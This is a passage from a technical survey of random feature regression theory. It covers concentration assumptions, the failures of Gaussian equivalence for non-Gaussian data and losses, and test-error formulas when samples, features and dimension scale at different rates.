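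Louart and colleagues prove their own version of the inequality. A quadratic form is not Lipschitz, because its slope grows with the length of the vector, so they first show that the length of z_j concentrates. The quadratic form is Lipschitz on vectors of moderate length, and longer vectors are too rare to matter.

Replacing every denominator with the same number 1 + δ gives

E[Q] ≈ Q̄ = ((p/n)K_n/(1 + δ) + γI)⁻¹, where δ = Tr(K_n Q̄)/n.

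The error in this approximation is at most of order n^(−1/2+ε) for any ε > 0. Louart and colleagues used the approximation to derive an exact limit for the training error. They also conjectured a matching formula for the test error, but said that concentration arguments alone did not seem able to prove it. In the conjectured formula, the average predictor is kernel ridge regression with a penalty of (1 + δ)λ/p instead of λ/p. If K_n is invertible and p > n, δ tends to n/(p − n) as λ goes to 0. This limiting value is 1 at p = 2n and 10 at p = 1.1n, and it grows without bound as p approaches the interpolation threshold, p = n.

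Adamczak's condition is easier to meet because it concerns only convex functions. By a theorem of Talagrand, a vector of d independent ±1 coin flips satisfies it with a constant that does not depend on d. The same vector fails the condition for general Lipschitz functions. For instance, its distance to the nearest ±1 vector with no more +1s than −1s is zero about half the time and otherwise usually of order d^(1/4). But a convex function of the features is generally not a convex function of the input, because the activation is applied in between. Proofs that start from random inputs therefore tend to assume Lipschitz concentration, meaning concentration for all Lipschitz functions.

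### Why wide models can fit every label

Many results concern models that fit their training labels exactly, which requires ZZᵀ to be invertible. For inputs of length √d, the kernel table expands as

K_n = μ0²·11ᵀ + μ1²XXᵀ/d + μ2²(XXᵀ/d)^(2) + μ3²(XXᵀ/d)^(3) + …,

where 1 is the vector of ones and the superscript (k) means raising each entry to the power k. By Schur's product theorem, none of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so an extra term can never lower the smallest eigenvalue of the sum.

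The constant and linear terms together have rank at most d + 1, so with a linear activation K_n is singular once n exceeds d + 1. The higher terms of a nonlinear activation remove this singularity. In the matrix with exponent k, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are typically of order d^(−k/2). If n is much smaller than d^k, the off-diagonal entries are too small to bring the smallest eigenvalue far below 1. The smallest eigenvalue of K_n is then at least about the sum of μ_k² over all such k. For a ReLU with n of order d, the sum is μ*² ≈ 0.091. If n lies between d² and d³, the sum no longer includes the quadratic term, and the lower bound falls to 0.011.

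These figures are for infinitely many features. With finitely many, ZZᵀ/p fluctuates around K_n. In their proof for spurious correlations, Bombari and Mondelli control these fluctuations by requiring p to be much larger than n log⁴n, which excludes values of p near n.

A lower bound on the eigenvalues also limits the coefficients. The shortest exact solution satisfies

‖â‖² = yᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹y ≤ ‖y‖²/(p·μ*²),

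up to a factor close to 1, which for a ReLU and labels of ±1 is about 11n/p. Without such a bound, a small change to one label could change the predictions enormously.

In Bombari and Mondelli's paper on memorisation, all of these steps appear in one calculation. Suppose a model already fits n − 1 samples exactly, and training then adds a sample (x_1, y_1). Let P be the projection onto the directions in feature space that are perpendicular to the feature vectors of the other n − 1 samples. If f₋₁ is the model without the new sample, its prediction at another input x changes by

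(y_1 − f₋₁(x_1)) · z(x)ᵀPz(x_1)/‖Pz(x_1)‖².

The denominator is positive because the kernel matrix is invertible. P does not depend on x_1, so the Hanson–Wright inequality applies to both the numerator and the denominator. Bombari and Mondelli take an x with the same background as x_1 but an unrelated foreground, and prove that the ratio is close to a constant. If the background makes up half the coordinates, they prove that this constant is at least 0.06 for the ReLU, so at least 6 per cent of the correction for a training image carries over to any image with the same background.

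### Sub-Gaussian projections are not enough

The earlier mixture x = b·g, where g is standard Gaussian and b² is 0 or 2 with equal probability, is sub-Gaussian, but its length does not concentrate. Its covariance is the identity, and its sub-Gaussian constant does not depend on d.

The features do not stay sub-Gaussian in the same sense. With 4,000 ReLU features, the linear combination with equal coefficients and a unit-norm coefficient vector is 0 when b = 0 and about 36 otherwise, and it always differs from its mean by about 18. If Lipschitz functions of x concentrated as they do for a Gaussian vector, a deviation this large would have a probability of about 4 in 100 million.

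Quadratic forms fail as well, because xᵀAx is close to b²Tr A, not to Tr A. Least squares on the raw inputs is enough to show what this does to the test error. For Gaussian inputs, label noise of variance τ² adds τ²d/(n − d) to the error. In the mixture, half of the samples are zero and carry no information about the coefficients. The other n/2 samples are √2 times Gaussian, and the noise term becomes

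τ² · ½ · d/(n/2 − d) = τ²d/(n − 2d).

With three samples per dimension, this is τ² instead of 0.5τ². The peak also moves from n = d to n = 2d, although both input distributions have the same mean and covariance. A formula based only on the covariance is therefore wrong for the mixture, and a better proof technique would not fix it.

The eigenvalue argument also fails, because all the zero inputs have the same feature vector and no choice of coefficients can fit different labels for them. A milder mixture, with b² equal to 0.5 or 1.5, avoids this problem but not the failure of the quadratic forms.

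Many papers exclude such examples by fixing the length of the inputs at √d. Bombari and Mondelli point out that preprocessing can achieve this, and rescaling the nonzero inputs in the mixture places them uniformly on a sphere. But a fixed length is not always enough. Suppose a quarter of the inputs vary only in the first half of their coordinates and the rest only in the second half. Let each coordinate that varies be an independent Gaussian with variance 2, so that every input has length close to √d. All projections are sub-Gaussian, with a constant that does not depend on d. With n = 3d, however, the noise adds 0.71τ² to the error of least squares, compared with 0.5τ² for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. Lipschitz concentration rules this example out, because the length of the first half of x is a Lipschitz function that takes values only near 0 or √d. Bombari and Mondelli assume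 both a fixed length and Lipschitz concentration.

Weaker assumptions on the inputs can be enough when a proof relies on the randomness of the weights. Iurada and colleagues assume only sub-Gaussian inputs of length √d for their theorems on data reconstruction. In their proof, the quadratic expressions concentrate because the weights are random, and the inputs enter mainly through inner products. Louart and colleagues' training error formula assumes no input distribution at all. It requires bounded labels and a bounded largest singular value of X/√d, and it uses K_n computed from the actual training inputs, so it can still be applied to the mixture. However, a user has to compute K_n, whereas Mei and Montanari's formula needs only a few numbers.

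### Hypercontractivity

When n and p grow like powers of d, the Lipschitz transfer is too weak, and the features include quadratic and higher functions of the input, whose tails are heavier than Gaussian. Mei and colleagues stress that their analysis does not need sub-Gaussian features, unlike some general results on ridge regression. They use hypercontractivity instead, a bound on high moments in terms of the variance. For every integer k there must be a constant C such that

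E[h(x)^(2k)] ≤ C · E[h(x)²]^k

for every function h in the span of the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. They require the same for the corresponding functions of the weights.

For a standard Gaussian G, the quadratic function (G² − 1)/√2 has variance 1 and a fourth moment of 15, compared with 3 for G itself. Its tails are heavier, but its fourth moment does not depend on the dimension. The condition fails for a d-dimensional vector with √d in one random position and zeros elsewhere, because its first coordinate has mean square 1 and a fourth moment of d. Mei and colleagues call functions that meet the condition "delocalized", meaning that they take values of about their typical size for most inputs.

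Moment bounds can replace Gaussian tails because the proofs mostly need to control the largest of n values. If h has mean square 1 and its 2k-th moment is at most C, Markov's inequality bounds the chance that |h(x)| exceeds t by C/t^(2k). The largest of n values is then at most of order n^(1/(2k)), which is smaller than any chosen power of n when k is large enough. Factors of this size would make a formula for the error inaccurate near p = n. They matter less in Mei and colleagues' theorem, where n and p differ by a power of d.

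Hypercontractivity does not exclude the mixture b·g. A linear function of it with variance 1 has a fourth moment of 6, which is twice the Gaussian value but still bounded. Mei and colleagues therefore add another condition. Once the kernel's leading eigenfunctions are removed, the rest of K(x_i, x_i) must be nearly the same for every training input. They describe this as a symmetry condition, under which most inputs are roughly equivalent. They can then replace the high-degree part of the kernel matrix with a multiple of the identity, as the proportional theory does with μ*²I. For the ReLU, K(x, x) is proportional to ‖x‖², which varies with b, so the mixture fails this condition.

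Wu and colleagues, like Defilippis and colleagues, instead assume the conclusion of the Hanson–Wright step, namely that quadratic forms in the kernel's eigenfunctions have tails of order exp(−t/C). This holds when the eigenfunctions behave like independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, or when convex Lipschitz functions of them concentrate. But it is a strong condition for nonlinear eigenfunctions. For example, if G is a standard Gaussian, the square of (G² − 1)/√2 exceeds t with probability roughly exp(−√(t/2)), far larger than exp(−t/C) for large t.

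### Heavy-tailed inputs and weights

With heavy tails, upper bounds on the error are easier to keep than exact formulas. For stochastic gradient descent, Liu and colleagues replace Gaussian or spherical inputs with a condition on fourth moments. Let φ be the feature vector of a random input, scaled by 1/√p, and Σ the average of φφᵀ for given weights. Roughly, the condition requires

E[(φᵀAφ)φφᵀ] ≤ r · Tr(ΣA)Σ

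for some constant r and every matrix A without negative eigenvalues. (The inequality means that the difference has no negative eigenvalues, and the actual condition also averages over the weights.) For ReLU features, multiplying an input by b multiplies the features by b. The mixture therefore doubles the left side, since E[b⁴] = 2, and leaves Σ unchanged. Liu and colleagues' moment condition still holds, with a constant twice as large. If the inputs have infinite fourth moments, it fails.

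An exact formula may still exist for inputs of the form b·g, but it must depend on the distribution of b. In ridge regression on the raw inputs, the leave-one-out step produces the average of b²/(1 + b²s), where s is the limit of a trace. This average is 1/(1 + s) for Gaussian inputs and 1/(1 + 2s) for the mixture. As the penalty goes to zero, s tends to d/(n − d) for Gaussian inputs and d/(n − 2d) for the mixture, which are the two noise terms found above.

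Heavy-tailed weights can improve a random feature model. Louart and colleagues simulated a classification task with two classes of mean-zero Gaussian input. In one class the first half of the coordinates had variance 1 and the second half variance 4, and in the other the order was reversed. They used the activation 1 − u²/2, with 256 dimensions, 512 features and 1,024 training samples. Up to overall scale, the average of ⟨w, x⟩² within a class is Σ w_k²v_k, where v_k is the variance of coordinate k. If the weights are coin flips, every w_k² is 1, so this average is the same for both classes and does not help to separate them. For other weights the two averages differ by an amount that grows with the variance of w_k². When the weights have variance 1, the variance of w_k² is 2 for Gaussian weights and 4 for weights from a Student t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which has heavier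 tails.

The simulated errors followed this order. With coin-flip weights, the test error stayed above 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Gaussian weights brought it below 1, and Student weights brought it much lower. The theoretical curve was slightly off for the Student weights and further off for weights with heavier tails. Louart and colleagues attribute the mismatch to simulations too small for weights with such large high moments. Their theorem covers neither the Student weights nor the quadratic activation, so the evidence here comes only from simulation.

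### The assumptions compared

| Work | Inputs | Weights | Activation | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Montanari | Uniform on a sphere | Uniform on a sphere | At most exponential growth; μ0, μ1, μ* ≠ 0 | Exact test error |
| Louart and colleagues | Fixed; X/√d has bounded norm | Lipschitz functions of Gaussians | Lipschitz | Exact training error |
| Hu and Lu | Gaussian | Gaussian | Odd, three bounded derivatives | Gaussian equivalence |
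| Liu and colleagues | Length of order √d, fourth-moment condition | Gaussian | Lipschitz | Upper bounds for stochastic gradient descent |
| Mei and colleagues | Hypercontractive eigenfunctions, near-constant kernel diagonal | Same conditions | Any that meets these conditions | Test error when n and p are far apart |
| Bombari and Mondelli, on memorisation | Lipschitz concentration, fixed length | Gaussian | Lipschitz, nonlinear | Influence of one training sample |
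| Bombari and Mondelli, on spurious correlations | Lipschitz concentration | Gaussian | Lipschitz, nonlinear, odd, μ1 ≠ 0 | Same predictions as linear ridge regression |
| Iurada and colleagues | Sub-Gaussian, fixed length | Gaussian | Lipschitz with Lipschitz derivative; conditions on Hermite coefficients | Recovery of training inputs |
| Wu and colleagues | Quadratic forms in eigenfunctions concentrate | Same condition | Any that meets this condition | Formula for the student's error |

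### Which assumptions the results need

A result needs an assumption if the result is false without it. Exact interpolation of arbitrary labels needs a nonlinear activation once n exceeds d + 1. Error formulas based only on the covariance need quadratic forms to concentrate, because each of the two mixtures above gives a different error from Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. Data reconstruction needs an activation that is neither even nor odd. With the ReLU, whose odd part is linear, Iurada and colleagues sometimes recovered the negative of a training image.

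Mei and Montanari proved their exact formula on the sphere without assuming that the activation is Lipschitz. Louart and colleagues tested discontinuous and non-Lipschitz activations on images of handwritten sevens and nines, and their formulas still matched the simulated errors closely, though less well than for Lipschitz activations. Louart and colleagues expect the theory to extend to polynomials and piecewise Lipschitz functions.

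Assuming that the activation is odd also looks like a convenience. Hu and Lu's simulations with the ReLU, which is not odd, support this, and Bombari and Mondelli say they assume oddness for theoretical convenience. An exactly fixed length looks like a convenience too, provided that the lengths vary little. Mei and colleagues add the assumption of a gap in the kernel's eigenvalues, but they believe a more complicated formula could avoid it, and they already do without it for kernel ridge regression.

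The answer is open for other combinations of assumptions. None of the theorems in the table gives an exact test error for a discontinuous activation on inputs that satisfy only Lipschitz concentration, or for weights with tails as heavy as those of Student's t-distribution. It is also unclear how much of Lipschitz concentration is necessary. The proofs apply it to all Lipschitz functions, but the formulas depend only on particular quadratic forms, such as z_jᵀQ_j z_j.

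A practitioner can check part of the requirement by computing the feature vector of each input and comparing the vectors' lengths. For Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions and many ReLU features, the lengths vary by only about 2 per cent. If they vary by much more in a real dataset, a formula that assumes concentration may be wrong. Equal lengths do not guarantee that the requirement holds, because the inputs that vary in only half of their coordinates would also pass this check.

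## Where the Gaussian replacement gives wrong answers

The theorems on Gaussian equivalence assume Gaussian inputs, with n and p proportional to d. Outside those conditions, the Gaussian model can predict the wrong training error, test error or interpolation threshold, sometimes no matter how large the dimension is. Wen, Hu and colleagues work out the clearest case in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*. They keep the inputs Gaussian but let n and p grow like d², so that the model can learn quadratic functions.

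### A quadratic part that stays non-Gaussian

Their introductory example is regression on all degree-2 polynomials of x. The features are h_2(x_i) = (x_i² − 1)/√2 for each coordinate and x_i x_j for each pair, which makes d(d + 1)/2 in total. This is roughly the kernel limit of random features with a purely quadratic activation. Every linear combination of these features has the form

f(x) = (xᵀBx − Tr B)/√2

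for some symmetric matrix B. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of B, f(x) is the sum Σ b_k h_2(z_k), where the b_k are the eigenvalues and the z_k are independent standard Gaussians. If the squared eigenvalues add up to 1, f has variance 1 and fourth moment

E[f⁴] = 3 + 12Σ b_k⁴.

A standard Gaussian has a fourth moment of 3, so f is close to Gaussian only if every eigenvalue is small. The converse also holds, because a sum of this kind becomes Gaussian if its fourth moment tends to 3. This is a theorem of Nualart and Peccati, which the paper's proofs rely on.

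If a target with variance 1 is a random combination of the features, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix is about 2/√d and its fourth moment is about 3 + 24/d, so it becomes Gaussian as d grows. The single-index target h_2(⟨u, x⟩), with u of length 1, also has variance 1, but the only nonzero eigenvalue of its matrix uuᵀ is 1, and its fourth moment is 15 in every dimension.

Ridge regression recovers a fraction α of the target and adds an error of size s that is spread thinly over many eigenvectors. On a fresh input, the prediction therefore behaves like

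αG_1 + sG_2

for the random target, where G_1 is the target's own value and G_2 is an independent standard Gaussian. For the single-index target it behaves like

α(G_1² − 1)/√2 + sG_2,

where G_1 is now ⟨u, x⟩. The squared Gaussian has a chi-squared distribution, which is skewed, and no Gaussian model can reproduce it.

The two targets give the same mean squared error, (1 − α)² + s², but different classification errors. Suppose α = s = 1/2, which makes the squared error 0.5, and the model has to predict whether the target is positive. For the random target, the prediction and the target are jointly Gaussian with correlation 1/√2, so the predicted sign is wrong 25 per cent of the time. For the single-index target, numerical integration gives 28.7 per cent.

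### Four pairs of losses

Wen and colleagues ran the same comparison with ReLU random features in 50 dimensions, with 1,250 training samples. They trained with either squared or hinge loss, and measured test error as either squared error or the share of predictions with the wrong sign. One target was 1 + 2h_2(⟨u, x⟩) + h_3(⟨u, x⟩). The other had quadratic and cubic parts of the same size but with random coefficients. The Gaussian model makes identical predictions for the two targets.

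The Gaussian predictions were right for all four pairs of losses when the target had random coefficients, but only for the pair with two squared losses when the target was single-index.

The wrong predictions after hinge-loss training, even for the squared test error, come from how the loss affects the fit. At the minimum, the gradient of the penalty balances a sum over the training samples of each feature vector times the derivative of the loss. For squared loss, that derivative is linear in the model's prediction, so the fit depends on the data only through sums of products of features and labels. The derivative of the hinge loss jumps where yf(x) = 1, so the fit depends on how many samples lie on each side of the jump, and therefore on the whole distribution of the model's predictions.

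The Gaussian model also gives the wrong interpolation threshold for classification, as simulations with d = 50 and n = 1,125 showed. This threshold is the smallest p at which some choice of coefficients matches the sign of every training label. For random labels it is p = n/2, lower than the p = n of regression because only the signs have to match. When the labels depend on ⟨u, x⟩, fewer than n/2 features are enough.

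### Adding the missing features

The repair is to treat the direction u separately. Write v = ⟨u, x⟩. The conditional Gaussian model replaces the feature vector σ(Wx) with

μ0·1 + μ1r_1v + μ2r_2h_2(v) + a Gaussian vector independent of v,

where r_1 has entries ⟨w_j, u⟩ and r_2 has entries ⟨w_j, u⟩². The labels still depend on the true v. The Gaussian vector has the covariance of everything else in the features, so the only non-Gaussian addition is the single term in h_2(v). A target that depends on k directions needs k(k + 1)/2 such terms, or six for three directions.

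The length of r_2 explains why the simpler model works when p is proportional to d. A coefficient vector of length 1 can multiply h_2(v) by at most

μ2‖r_2‖ ≈ μ2√(3p)/d.

With d = 1,000 and p = 4,000, this is 0.11μ2, and it tends to zero as d grows with p/d fixed. With p = d², it is 1.7μ2 for every d. Each feature has an h_2(v) component of order only 1/d, but a fit with d² features can add up these components.

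Wen and colleagues prove that the training error has the same limit in the random feature model and the conditional Gaussian model. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, weight vectors uniform on the unit sphere, and a ridge penalty that shrinks very slowly, if at all. The loss must be convex with three bounded derivatives, although they say squared loss needs only minor changes to the proof. The activation must be a polynomial whose linear coefficient μ1 shrinks like a small power of 1/d, an assumption they describe as technical. For the test error, the theorem also requires a smooth test loss, some curvature in the training loss, and a condition on how the conditional model responds to small changes in its objective.

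These theorems do not cover the experiment with four pairs of losses, because the ReLU is not a polynomial, the hinge loss has a kink and the share of wrong signs is not a smooth loss. The conditional model still correctly predicted the errors for all four pairs and the location of the interpolation threshold.

The proof swaps samples one at a time, as Hu and Lu did, but in two rounds. The first round replaces the cubic and higher parts of the features with Gaussian noise, and the second replaces the quadratic parts that do not lie along u. If the target does not depend on any individual direction, no direction needs separate treatment, so the conditional model reduces to the ordinary Gaussian one.

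### Three meanings of universality

The literature calls results of this kind "universality", but the word has several meanings. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate three:

- Performance universality means that the test error or accuracy is the same as for Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance.
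- Score universality means that the score, the fitted prediction ⟨â, x⟩ on a fresh input, has a Gaussian distribution.
- Minimiser universality means that the fitted coefficient vector â has a Gaussian distribution over draws of the training set.

They derive a formula for the score. If ā is the average of â over training sets, then

⟨â, x⟩ ≈ ⟨ā, x⟩ + bz,

where z is an independent standard Gaussian and b measures how much the fit varies between training sets. The variation in â is spread over many coordinates, so its contribution to the score averages out to a Gaussian. The vector ā is fixed, and ⟨ā, x⟩ has whatever distribution the data have in that direction. The score is therefore Gaussian only if the data are Gaussian along ā, even when â itself is Gaussian.

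In one experiment, the data had 30 independent features whose distributions had two peaks, with 50 samples and a noisy linear target. Yaakoubi and colleagues trained with the loss

(1 − η)(f(x) − y)² + η|f(x) − y|

and a ridge penalty. At η = 0, which is squared loss, Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave the right test error although the score was clearly not Gaussian. Performance universality thus held without score universality. For η above zero, the Gaussian data no longer predicted the test error.

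Only part of this theory has been proved. The formulas for ā and b depend on a conjectured extension of the convex Gaussian min–max theorem. The theorem compares an optimisation problem containing a Gaussian data matrix with a simpler one containing only two Gaussian vectors, and the conjecture is that a similar comparison holds for non-Gaussian data that concentrate. The paper also uses the conjecture to derive its result that the error of ridge regression with a linear target depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, which other researchers had already proved for more restricted kinds of data. The formula for the score also assumes minimiser universality. Yaakoubi and colleagues know of no counterexample to this assumption when n and p are proportional.

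Two results hold without the conjecture. The fitted vector â concentrates, meaning that any function of â with Lipschitz constant 1 fluctuates by only order 1/√n, and a smooth penalty is nearly quadratic around ā. Both results require a smooth loss or penalty. The absolute error |f(x) − y| has a kink, so the experiment with η above zero goes beyond the theory's assumptions.

Yaakoubi and colleagues also tested the formula on MNIST. They merged the digits 3 and 6 into one class and 4 and 7 into the other, then trained a linear classifier on the raw pixels. A Gaussian curve with the right mean and variance fitted the histogram of the classifier's scores badly, while their corrected formula matched it closely. Replacing the images with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance also changed the classifier's performance substantially. The test did not use random features, but it shows that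 matching the mean and covariance may not be enough on a standard dataset.

### Mixtures of classes

Images of different digits form several clusters, but a single Gaussian has only one. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, asked when this difference matters. They took inputs from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, with labels that depend only on the input's component along a single direction u. They derived the errors with the replica method, a heuristic from statistical physics, and did not give a full proof.

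When the inputs form two clusters centred at m and −m, their component along u is ±⟨u, m⟩ plus Gaussian noise. If u is a random direction in high dimension, ⟨u, m⟩ is close to zero and the clusters overlap almost completely along u, but if u points along m, they may appear as two separate peaks. Pesce and colleagues find that a single Gaussian gives the right errors if u is uncorrelated with the cluster centres and the clusters share a covariance matrix. They also assume a ridge penalty and a symmetry between positive and negative labels. The single Gaussian gives the wrong errors if u is even slightly correlated with the centres, or if the clusters' covariances differ greatly.

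Pesce and colleagues passed MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 through random features and generated labels from a random direction. The training errors followed the formula for Gaussian data. But a random direction is nearly uncorrelated with the cluster centres, whereas the real labels of these datasets are closely related to the clusters. Given the result above, agreement on random labels is weak evidence that the formula would work for the real ones.

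An obvious remedy is to use one Gaussian per class. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a mixture can replace the data in various settings, including random features. The argument assumes that the scores are Gaussian within each class. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) points out that one cannot check this condition from the data distribution, and works out when the replacement is valid in a specific model.

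Mai and Liao model the input as a linear combination of independent factors. A few informative factors have the form ys_k + e_k, where y = ±1 is the class, s_k is the signal strength and e_k is noise with variance 1. The remaining factors are pure noise. They prove that the Gaussian mixture gives the right training and test accuracy if and only if the noise in every informative factor is Gaussian. The distribution of the uninformative factors does not matter, because the fitted classifier puts only a small weight on each of them.

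Suppose a classifier's score is a single informative factor with s = √2 plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/4. If e is Gaussian, the classifier is wrong on 8.5 per cent of inputs. If e is instead a coin flip with values ±1, which has the same mean and variance, the classifier is wrong on 2.4 per cent.

Training with squared loss produces the same classifier in both cases. Mai and Liao prove that this is true of no other loss in the class they consider. They regard it as a limitation, because the classifier cannot adapt to the shape of the noise. One of their experiments used 800 samples in 200 dimensions, with two informative factors of strengths 1.5 and 0.5. The noise in the stronger factor was +1 or −1 with equal probability. That factor therefore equals 0.5 or 2.5 in one class and −0.5 or −2.5 in the other, so its sign alone identifies the class with certainty. Logistic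 loss gave higher accuracy than squared loss with the best penalty. It did not do so on the matching Gaussian mixture, which agrees with earlier proofs that squared loss is optimal there.

### One dominant direction

Gaussian equivalence in its usual form also implies that random features do no better than a linear model when n and p are proportional to d. On real data they often do better. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features*, explain this with Gaussian inputs whose variance is 1 + θ along one direction and 1 along all others. The target depends on a single direction u, and c is the cosine of the angle between u and the dominant direction. The model is ridge regression, so the equivalence fails here under squared loss.

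Let ρ_j be the correlation between ⟨w_j, x⟩ and ⟨u, x⟩, and let ν_k be the Hermite coefficients of the target. The average product of feature j and the label is approximately

μ0ν0 + μ1ν1ρ_j + μ2ν2ρ_j² + ….

The usual Gaussian model keeps only the constant and linear terms. If all directions have the same variance, ρ_j is of order 1/√d, and the vector of quadratic terms over all p features has length of order √p/d, which is negligible. If the dominant direction coincides with u, ρ_j rises to order √(θ/d) and the length to order θ√p/d. With d = 400, p = 500 and θ = 20, the length increases from about 0.06 to about 1.1, ignoring constant factors.

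Demir and Doğan simulated this case with a ReLU target and compared the best cubic activation with the best linear one. The two had nearly the same test error for c up to 0.3, and the cubic activation was clearly better for c above 0.6. With c = 1, the difference appeared once θ exceeded about 11. A fixed activation can still have a higher test error than the best linear one, as ReLU did at some sample sizes because of double descent.

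The activation and the target must also share a nonlinear component. Tanh features still behaved like a linear model on a ReLU target, because tanh has no quadratic component and ReLU has no cubic component.

Demir and Doğan propose a polynomial activation plus noise as a replacement, with the polynomial's degree depending on the largest ρ_j. For odd activations and θ growing more slowly than √d, they prove that it gives the same training error and, under further conditions, the same test error. The proof gives a sufficient condition for the linear model to be accurate, but it does not show that the linear model fails otherwise. Throughout the range that the proof covers, θ√p/d tends to zero, so the advantage of nonlinear features should fade as d grows. The simulations with θ = √d = 20 are at the edge of that range.

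The effect also appears with photographs. Demir and Doğan used CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, and varied the correlation between images and labels by mixing the true labels with random ones. The gap between the random feature model and the noisy linear model widened as the correlation grew, while the polynomial model stayed close to the random feature model throughout.

### What squared loss hides

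Apart from the case of the dominant direction, these failures have the same cause. A score is the sum of many small contributions, so it is Gaussian unless the fit gives substantial weight to a direction in which the features are not Gaussian. Training gives such a direction substantial weight when it helps to predict the labels. When the labels are unrelated to the structure of the data, training doesn't align the fit with that structure, so experiments with random targets tend to confirm the equivalence.

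The alignment goes undetected under squared loss because the fit and its error then depend only on averages of products, which the Gaussian model reproduces. That model can therefore match the mean squared error of ridge regression perfectly and still give wrong predictions for accuracy or for a model trained with logistic loss. A histogram of scores on fresh inputs is a more sensitive check. In the experiment with two-peaked features, it was visibly non-Gaussian even at η = 0, where the predicted test error was correct.

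Agreement under squared loss also requires the Gaussian model to have the right covariances, including those between features and labels. With a dominant direction, the noisy linear model omits part of the covariance with the labels, so its squared error is wrong too. Matching the covariances is still not enough if input lengths vary randomly, as in the earlier mixture of zero and Gaussian vectors.

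## Error formulas that do not fix the ratio of samples, features and dimension

Even where a Gaussian model gives the right errors, most of the exact formulas so far describe a limit in which n, p and d grow together at chosen rates. A real dataset has only one n and one d, which don't determine a growth rate. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so n is about 77d and about a fifth of d²/2, the approximate number of coefficients in a quadratic function. Random features learn none of a target's quadratic part in the limit where n is proportional to d, but they learn some of it where n is proportional to d². Defilippis and colleagues object that any such scaling is artificial, because in practice it is hard to tell which regime applies.

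### Error that falls in stages

One response is to work out every power of d. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, keep Mei and Montanari's spherical inputs and weights but let n and p grow like any powers of d. Suppose the smaller of the two is of order d^ℓ for a whole number ℓ. The model then fits the target's components of degree below ℓ completely, those above ℓ not at all, and the degree-ℓ component in part. The test error tends to

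F_ℓ²·B + (F_{>ℓ}² + τ²)·V + F_{>ℓ}²,

where F_ℓ² is the mean square of the target's degree-ℓ part and F_{>ℓ}² that of everything above it. This is Mei and Montanari's formula with d^ℓ/ℓ! in place of d, the Hermite coefficient μ_ℓ in place of μ1, and the sum of μ_k² over k > ℓ in place of μ*². Double descent at n = p therefore recurs at every power of d, including powers such as d^1.5 that lie between two stages.

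The theorem requires a fixed positive penalty and an activation whose Hermite coefficients are nonzero up to degree ℓ, with at least one nonzero coefficient above it. ReLU meets this condition for ℓ = 1 and 2 but not for ℓ = 3, because its degree-3 coefficient is zero. The target's coefficients from degree ℓ upwards must also be random, although Hu and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for any fixed target.

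The choice of regime changes the predicted error for a dataset of MNIST's size. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere, which real images are not, the labels are noiseless, and the target has only linear and quadratic parts. For a very wide ReLU model with almost no penalty, the proportional formula gives an error of 1.01F_2², slightly more than the whole quadratic part. The formula for ℓ = 2 gives 0.81F_2², which means the model has learned about a fifth of the quadratic part.

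More data can also make the model worse. With very many features, V has a peak near n = d^ℓ/ℓ!, where the number of samples is about equal to the number of coefficients of degree ℓ. For a linear target in 1,000 dimensions with label noise of variance τ², a wide ReLU model with almost no penalty has an error of 0.17τ² at 100,000 samples, 0.90τ² at 500,000 and 0.11τ² at five million. Around 500,000 samples, the model has just enough data to estimate the quadratic coefficients, but too little to bring the estimates close to their true value of zero. Self-induced regularisation keeps this peak finite, whereas the peak at n = p grows without limit as the added penalty vanishes.

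Away from the peaks, Hu and colleagues summarise the error R(n, p) by the rule of thumb

R(n, p) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, p)}.

The error is roughly the larger of what n samples would allow with unlimited features and what p features would allow with unlimited samples.

Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2025), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, use the replica method to derive one set of equations that covers several degrees, and evaluate it at actual values of n, p and d. They assume Gaussian inputs and a random polynomial target. In one experiment, they trained a classifier with 10,000 features on 30-dimensional inputs, with labels that depended equally on a linear and a quadratic function. The error fell at n of order 30 and again at n of order 30², and peaked at n = p, all in agreement with the equations. When the labels depended only on a linear function, the error peaked at n of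 order 30² instead of falling. In that case, the theory matched the simulations only qualitatively around n = p.

For the same linear target, a larger model is not always better. With 40 samples, the error was lowest in overparametrised models, but with 200 or 400 samples, the best number of features was smaller than n. Aguirre-López and colleagues attribute this to the same overfitting of quadratic features.

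### A formula for any spectrum

Their equations still rely on the structure of Gaussian inputs. Defilippis and colleagues derived a deterministic equivalent, which is a non-random approximation to the test error. Their formula does not contain the dimension d, and it proves one that Simon and colleagues conjectured in 2023 from non-rigorous arguments.

The error formulas depend on the data and the random features through the eigenfunctions e_1, e_2, … of the kernel K, scaled to have mean square 1, and their eigenvalues ψ_1, ψ_2, …. The target is a sum Σ β_k e_k. For spherical inputs the eigenvalues come in blocks, with about d^ℓ/ℓ! eigenvalues equal to μ_ℓ²ℓ!/d^ℓ for each degree ℓ. For other data they can be any decreasing sequence with a finite sum.

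The formula depends on an effective ridge ν. Define

T(ν) = Σ ψ_k/(ψ_k + ν).

An eigenfunction with ψ_k much larger than ν adds nearly 1 to T, and one with ψ_k much smaller adds almost nothing, so T is roughly the number of eigenfunctions the model can learn. Writing κ = λ/p as in the kernel limit, ν is the solution of

ν(1 − T(ν)/n)(1 − T(ν)/p) = κ/n

for which T is below both n and p. (Defilippis and colleagues write this equation with a square root, but the two forms are equivalent.) If T is much smaller than n and p, ν is simply the penalty per sample, κ/n. As T approaches either limit, ν has to grow. Samples and features play symmetric roles here, and letting p go to infinity recovers Misiakiewicz and Montanari's equation for ridge regression.

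The errors follow from ν and three further sums:

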